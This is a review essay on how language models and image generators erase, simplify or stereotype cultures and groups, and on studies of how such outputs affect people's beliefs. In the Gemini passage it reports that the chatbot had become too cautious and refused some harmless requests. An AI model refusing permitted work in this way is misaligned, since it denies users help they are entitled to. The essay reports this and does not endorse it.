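Qadri, Davani and colleagues (2025), in *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models*, divide erasure into omission, where a culture doesn't appear, and simplification, where it appears only in a one-sided version. They tested for each separately in PaLM and PaLM 2, Google models much older than the paper.

To test for simplification, the researchers had PaLM write 2,500 descriptions of 50 cities and asked raters to mark the themes in each. Eight of the ten cities with the highest scores for culture were Western, and nine of the ten with the lowest were in Africa or Asia. The pattern roughly reversed for the economy. The researchers connect this to a long history of Western media portraying Europe as a place of civilisation and Africa as a place of development problems.

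The contrast is less stark than the rankings suggest. Raters found the culture theme in 21.4% of descriptions of African cities and the economy theme in 20.0%, so the simplification appears only when Africa is compared with other continents. Qadri and colleagues also acknowledge that the 11 raters, all contractors in India, may not have known enough about all 50 places.

To test for omission, researchers asked PaLM 2 questions like "I like art. Which city should I visit?" and collected 280 answers. Southern Europe appeared in 49% of them and Western Europe in 41%. Eight of the 22 regions, including Western, Eastern and Central Africa, never appeared. London was the only Northern European city the model suggested.

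Whether a score of zero suggests erasure again depends on the baseline. Micronesia also scored zero, but it has so few people that a list in proportion to population would usually leave it out too. Western Africa has about 5% of the world's people, so the same list would mention it in about 14 of the 280 answers. The expected figure would be lower if it were based on where tourists go. Western Africa's zero still looks like erasure on most defensible baselines, but that isn't true of all eight regions. Because of cases like this, Liu and colleagues ask evaluators to state the alternative they have in mind.

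*How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025) tested whether users can fix omissions by asking for more variety, using GPT-4's output on caste and religion in India. Repeated prompts and prompts that asked for diversity only partly changed which castes appeared, and Hindu narratives continued to dominate. The researchers suggest a winner-take-all effect, in which a small majority in the training data becomes an overwhelming one in the output. This could happen if a system always gives the most likely answer. If 60% of doctors in its training data were men, every doctor it produced would be a man.

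Simplification seems harder to count than omission, and researchers have tried quite different methods:

- For *TALES* (2025), people from the communities concerned marked errors and clichés in 540 generated stories about Indian cultures. They found misrepresentations in 88% of the stories, and more often in stories in Indian languages.
- Rettberg and Wigers, whose work *Which India Survives Translation?* (2026) describes, had GPT-4o mini write 11,800 stories for 236 nationalities. Nearly all had the same plot, in which someone reconnects with a small community by settling a minor conflict peacefully.

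The stories in the second set may contain no mistakes or insults, so an auditor who coded them one at a time could easily pass them all.

### Image generators and the side effects of a remedy

Early results for image generators resembled those for text. In a 2023 audit, Federico Bianchi and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion, a widely used generator, ordinary prompts that named traits, occupations or objects. Prompts for occupations exaggerated racial and gender gaps beyond those in the actual US workforce, so the system failed even the more lenient standard in the doctor example. Prompts for everyday objects tended to produce American versions. Explicitly asking for a counter-stereotype did not reliably help.

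Those results describe the first generation of popular image generators and don't show how the image and video generators of 2026 behave. To show that the skews had shrunk, an auditor would need to run the same prompts on a current system and compare the results with the same baseline. For video, the auditor would also have to decide whether to count people, scenes or time on screen.

Developers can change a skew in a system's output, as Google did when it tuned its Gemini chatbot to show a range of people in generated pictures. In February 2024, users who asked for German soldiers from 1943 received pictures that included Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms, and Google paused Gemini's pictures of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, explained that the tuning had failed to account for prompts where showing a range was clearly wrong. He added that the model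 had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

Many people correctly saw the images of a racially mixed Wehrmacht as a historical error. The images also fit an argument that Katzman's team had made the year before. The simplest way to remove a stereotype is to give every group the same distribution of outputs, but this can deny that membership in a group shaped what happened to people, which is a form of erasure. Here, an attempt to avoid stereotypes produced images that hid the racial ideology for which the Wehrmacht fought.

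Katzman's team describe several cases in which reducing one representational harm can cause another. Deleting gender tags is the obvious way to avoid reifying gender, but it conflicts with the obvious way to avoid erasing a group, which is to make sure that the group's tag exists and works. Removing the tags for a religion's clothing prevents a system from misapplying them in a demeaning way, but the system then fails to recognise the clothing. When Tumblr banned adult content, it also took down posts from queer communities.

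They don't think a general rule can resolve these conflicts, and suggest considering who will use the system. A social media company might reasonably drop a risky tag, but for blind users who rely on tags to learn what a picture shows, the omission could be worse than an occasional error. Gemini's designers had a harder problem because the same system had to serve people who wanted a picture of any doctor and people who wanted a picture of a particular army.

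### Why practitioners build their own tests

People who evaluate commercial systems have to make these choices under deadlines, and many build their own tests. Emma Harvey and colleagues interviewed 12 of them for *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*. No published instrument had been used by more than one or two interviewees, and all 12 had rejected instruments for not fitting the system they were evaluating. A benchmark of general stereotypes about race, for instance, may have little to do with what a workplace assistant is likely to write.

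Some interviewees lost trust in an instrument after looking at its data. One examined a dataset for detecting gender bias and found that many of its samples merely contained words about gender. Others kept finding mislabelled examples. Half were uneasy about using any public benchmark, because a model may have seen the answers in training. Even a trustworthy score was hard to interpret without a stated baseline, as in the doctor example. One interviewee asked, "when will this number become problematic?"

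Some obstacles were unrelated to quality, such as company rules about customer data and licences, and staff's lack of time to search for existing tools. One employer wanted something like a software test, with about 30 cases that must never fail, and it isn't obvious how to reduce a large benchmark to such a test. Several interviewees gave low priority to measuring harms they didn't know how to fix.

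Harvey's team recommend that designers define the harm before building the instrument, publish the range of scores it gives on known datasets, and make its parts easy to adapt. These steps would help with validity and interpretation. The interview sample is small and probably skewed towards people with complaints. The team emailed 73 strangers and interviewed only one of them. The interviews therefore show what kinds of problem exist but not how common they are.

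Better instruments wouldn't remove the commercial obstacle. According to *Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms* (2024), an earlier report on the same interviews, two of the 12 interviewees saw less commercial incentive to measure representational harms than other kinds. Some interviewees had colleagues who thought well-trained models were so unlikely to produce openly demeaning text that nobody needed to check for it. Those colleagues may be right about openly demeaning text, but the recent audits found most of the harm in the personas and the South African stories, which would pass such a check.

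## Interviews and experiments: what these outputs do to people

An audit can show that a language model repeatedly casts Maria as the struggling student, but not whether the stories hurt readers or lower their opinion of people called Maria. Researchers have looked for such effects by interviewing users and by running experiments that control what participants see.

### What users of image search said

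Shelby's team illustrate erasing and alienating with quotations from a single study. In *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022) asked 23 people to look for harmful behaviour in Google Images and other systems. Each participant first spent about an hour searching for pictures while thinking aloud. The researchers set some of the searches, including ones for a librarian, a thug and a wedding, because they expected skewed results. Participants then kept a diary for two weeks, in which 22 of them filed a total of 160 reports. Some later met in workshops to discuss a selection of these reports.

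Shelby and colleagues slightly misdescribe the experience of the participant behind the "lesbian wedding" quotation. The researchers had asked for a picture of a wedding, and this participant typed "lesbian wedding" to avoid the usual results, explaining, "I'm so sick of [seeing] these straight weddings." Shelby's team put extra words in the brackets, which make it sound as if a search for lesbian weddings had returned straight ones. The remark is still evidence of erasure, but in the results for "wedding", which this user had learned to work around. Another participant searched for "women" instead of "beautiful women", expecting the longer phrase to bring up mostly white people and swimsuit models. Anyone who checked only these two participants' searches could easily miss the problem.

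The remark about not belonging is also weaker evidence of alienation than it looks, because the participant was explaining in general terms how a lack of representation does harm. DeVos and colleagues don't present it as an account of that person's own exclusion. Other participants did connect missing representation to their own lives. A bisexual participant wanted to see more couples of women, and a plus-size participant noticed that a search for "group of people" showed little variety in body size. But neither is quoted as feeling isolated, which the definition of alienation requires.

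Participants also disagreed about what the search results showed. In the results for "beautiful woman", one thought every race was represented, while another saw nobody with a different skin tone. One participant thought it would be fair for a search for "professor" to show mostly white men if most professors are white men.

The study gives a good idea of the kinds of harm people recognise, but its 160 reports are weak evidence of how often people notice them in ordinary use. The researchers told participants that the study was about harmful bias and paid them $5 for each diary report, up to $30. Nobody who described themselves as very conservative volunteered.

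### Software that guesses who someone is

The quotation about software that recognises only two genders comes from *It's Complicated* (Bennett, Gleason and colleagues, 2021), a study based on interviews with 25 people who use screen readers. These programs read a page aloud to blind people, including any descriptions attached to its pictures. All 25 interviewees were also Black, Indigenous, people of colour, non-binary or transgender. Many had used Seeing AI, an app that describes photos and sometimes guesses the age and gender of the people in them.

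The quoted participant, called Emmett, was talking about apps of this kind. Creo, who is neither a man nor a woman, took self-portraits out of curiosity, and the app described a 35-year-old woman in some and a 50-year-old man in others. Creo found this both entertaining and frustrating. Some participants simply enjoyed the mistakes, and one let her child's friends play with the app.

These complaints aren't clear cases of denying self-identification, because Creo chose to submit the photos, and Emmett's objections to errors and missing categories fit erasing and reifying at least as well. The researchers got better evidence when they asked about future systems that might describe people's race, gender and disabilities. Almost all participants (24 of 25) said that people must be able to control how software describes them and to opt in or out. This supports the view that accuracy alone isn't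 enough. However, a few non-binary and transgender participants wanted descriptions to assume their gender correctly, because they would find that affirming. For them, a more accurate system would remove at least some of the harm.

The same mistake doesn't hurt everyone equally. In a study by Bennett and colleagues, 19 participants knew that other people had misjudged their race or gender, and 13 of them said it had affected them badly. These 13 included nine of the 11 non-binary or transgender participants but only four of the 17 people of colour. The figures concern mistakes made by people, not software. The study also recruited largely through activist groups, so the proportions may not hold more widely.

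Participants also wanted to know what other people looked like. Nineteen said this was especially important when a conversation turned to identity, because sighted people could see who was speaking and they couldn't. A rule against describing anyone without consent would protect the person in a photograph but make the photograph harder for a blind person to understand. When the researchers asked participants to weigh better access against the risk of bias, six favoured releasing software that describes appearance, nine wanted developers to deal with the bias first, and ten doubted that such software was appropriate at all.

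### Image generators in South Asia

Shelby and Bennett both worked on *AI's Regimes of Representation* (Qadri et al., 2023), a larger study of people's reactions to AI images. Its 36 participants had close knowledge of Pakistan (15), India (13) or Bangladesh (8). Seventeen were academic researchers, nine worked in museums, the arts or similar fields, and ten had lived experience of the culture but did not necessarily work in such a field.

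Each participant attended two 90-minute focus groups with people from the same country. In the first, they discussed what makes a depiction of their culture good or bad. They then suggested prompts, which the researchers tested and edited into a set of 120. The researchers randomly assigned each prompt to two of four image generators and kept the first two pictures from each. In the second, every participant reviewed the pictures for four or five prompts and said what the systems got right and wrong.

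The researchers grouped the complaints into three kinds of failure:

- **Failing to recognise cultural subjects.** The systems could imitate Monet and Picasso but not the Pakistani painter Sadequain or the Bangladeshi painter Zainul Abedin. A prompt for Heer Ranjha, a Punjabi love story about a couple from the countryside, produced a man dressed like a king and no woman.
- **Amplifying cultural defaults.** "A photo of a house of worship" produced American-looking churches. Prompts about South Asia in general produced pictures that Pakistani and Bangladeshi participants saw as Indian, and a prompt for Bangladesh's Language Day produced Hindi text. Prompts about India tended to produce upper-caste, North Indian subjects.
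- **Perpetuating cultural tropes.** A participant who knew Peshawar for its markets, frescoes and old woodwork got "a dusty street with a few rickshaws". A Dalit academic, from the group at the bottom of India's caste hierarchy, said that pictures of Dalit daily life showed dirt and hardship but none of the community's songs or dances.

The tropes fit Shelby's taxonomy easily. The Peshawar street is a stereotype, and the Dalit scenes are both stereotyping and demeaning. The failure to recognise Sadequain's style fits less well. Qadri, Shelby and colleagues describe such failures as unequal quality of service and also link them to the erasure of Asian people in older media. Shelby's definition of erasing covers missing artifacts, but it doesn't distinguish leaving a culture out from trying to depict it and getting it wrong.

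The Bangladeshi pictures show Indian things where Bangladeshi ones should be. An evaluator who checked only whether South Asians appeared would find plenty of them and miss the problem. Corvi and colleagues define erasure to include treating distinct groups as if they were the same, and their definition fits this case better than one based on absence.

Participants also complained about whose perspective the pictures showed, and one said they felt like "tourist's photos". None of the six sub-types quite covers this complaint. A picture can be accurate and even flattering and still show a place only as a visitor would see it. Denying self-identification comes closest, but it concerns the label a system gives a person, not a community's chance to depict itself. Some participants hoped image generators could give communities that chance. Others doubted that inclusion would help, and one argued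 that making traditional art easy to mass-produce could push the people who practise it further into obscurity.

There is less evidence of harm from the pictures themselves. Participants mostly had older media in mind when they described concrete consequences. People abroad often ask one Indian participant whether India is full of slums, as in the film *Slumdog Millionaire*, and a Bangladeshi participant grew up with people assuming they were Indian. Participants feared that image generators would make such experiences more common. A participant from Pakistan did call AI's majority view "particularly disturbing" for anyone who doesn't fit it. Another warned that without empowering depictions "we stop imagining ourselves to be what we are". This warning is the closest any of the three studies comes to describing alienation, but it is a prediction.

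The researchers don't present the study as a systematic evaluation of the four generators, which are all old now. Participants had to speak English, and the researchers acknowledge that the group probably leaned towards urban, upper-class South Asians. The researchers also chose which pictures participants saw. In a later study described on Google Research's *Cynthia Bennett* page, 21 people with disabilities, health conditions or accessibility needs wrote and edited their own prompts, which is closer to how people use these systems.

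### Who recognises the harm

South Asian participants noticed different things depending partly on their caste and nationality. Only participants from an oppressed caste described the Dalit tropes in depth. Pakistani and Bangladeshi participants remarked more forcefully than the Indian groups on how Indian the pictures looked. An audit with raters from only one of these groups would probably miss some of these problems.

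*Investigating What Factors Influence Users' Rating of Harmful Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination* (2024) reports a much larger online experiment, in which 2,197 people rated the harmfulness of image search results, including some that earlier work had identified as biased. People from marginalised gender or sexual-orientation groups were more likely to rate the examples as severely harmful, but there was no similar pattern for people from marginalised racial groups. Experience of discrimination and having friends or family in a marginalised group also affected the ratings.

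These results suggest that an auditor can't find the right judges by demographics alone. Low harm ratings don't prove that an output is harmless, because people may absorb a bias they don't notice. *Representativeness and face-ism* (2022), a study of gender bias in image search, cites evidence that people with sexist attitudes are less likely to recognise gender-biased results.

### Whether skewed pictures change beliefs

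Seven participants in the study by DeVos's team reasoned that image search results were probably accurate. One participant, seeing mostly women in a set of results, concluded, "I guess it's a predominantly women's field." Experiments can measure how much images change people's beliefs in this way. Corvi's team and Chien and Danks dispute whether a changed belief is itself the harm, but the size of the change is worth knowing either way.

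*Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (Kay, Matuszek and Munson, 2015) compared Google's top 100 pictures for each of 45 occupations with US employment figures. The pictures were close to the figures, but they slightly exaggerated existing imbalances and slightly under-represented women overall. In an occupation that was 50% women, about 45% of the people pictured would be women. People also rated results more highly when they matched the stereotype of a job, which gives a search company that wants satisfied users a reason to leave the skew alone.

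The researchers then showed people manipulated results and asked how many men and women worked in each occupation. People's existing estimates were quite accurate, with real proportions accounting for about 72% of the variation in them. The manipulated results shifted estimates by about 7% on average, a small but statistically significant effect.

Labroots' *Google image search results can shift gender bias*, a news report on the study, explains that figure as the share of a person's later opinion that the pictures determined. On that reading, someone who believed that 40% of the workers in an occupation were women, and then saw results in which 80% were, would raise their estimate to about 43%, an increase of three percentage points rather than seven. Munson told reporters that the pictures shift perceptions, "at least in the short term".

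Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, found much larger effects by using jobs that people knew almost nothing about. They showed 130 Americans what looked like Google results for four occupations, including peruker (a wigmaker) and lapidary (a gem cutter). The pictures showed 90% men for some occupations and equal numbers of men and women for others. Before and after seeing them, participants said whether a man or a woman was more likely to do each job. They then chose between a male and a female applicant.

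After seeing the balanced pictures, participants named a woman as the more likely worker 58% of the time, compared with 31% after the pictures of mostly men. They also chose the female applicant roughly 24 percentage points more often. The researchers found no sign that the effect on beliefs differed between male and female participants.

But the pictures of mostly men didn't significantly change participants' initial beliefs. Most had already assumed that a man was more likely to do the job, and the balanced pictures changed their minds. Vlasceanu and Amodio suggest that the skewed pictures reinforced and so preserved this assumption. The experiment can't establish this, because it had no comparison group that saw no pictures.

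In a follow-up with 137 people, by contrast, pictures of mostly men did make beliefs more male-biased, although pictures in which 70% of the people were women shifted them about three times as far the other way. Skewed results can therefore strengthen a stereotype, but the evidence that different pictures can weaken one is more consistent. Some of the change may also come from participants guessing what the researchers were looking for, since they saw both kinds of results and answered the same question twice.

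The contrast with Kay's experiment makes sense if pictures matter most when people know little about what they show. Most Americans have met many nurses but no perukers. If the same holds for places, a generated picture of a dusty street would influence beliefs about Peshawar more among people who have never been to Pakistan than among people who live in the city. Residents might still find the picture insulting, but researchers would need to measure that effect separately.

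Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) claim more broadly, in *Online images amplify gender bias*, that the growth of images online significantly worsens gender bias. They note that people process images more quickly and implicitly than text and remember them better, so results from image search may not apply to chatbots. Search engines also show dozens of pictures side by side, which DeVos and colleagues found made patterns easier to spot, while someone who asks a chatbot for a story usually reads one at a time. A skew in the stories might therefore have less effect, or it might be harder to notice and discount.

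The hiring task is some of the best evidence for Crawford's claim that representational harm leads to allocative harm. Vlasceanu and Amodio estimate that about two-thirds of the pictures' effect on hiring choices came from changing whom participants thought of as typical. That estimate may be too high, because participants had just said who was likely to do the job and may have wanted to be consistent. They were also choosing between two photographs for an imaginary vacancy, moments after seeing the search results. A real employer would have CVs and interviews, and might have seen the pictures months before.

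Even a lasting change in individual beliefs wouldn't show that women's standing in society had fallen. To show that, researchers would need evidence such as hiring records from before and after a search engine changed its results, and they would still have to rule out other causes from the same period.
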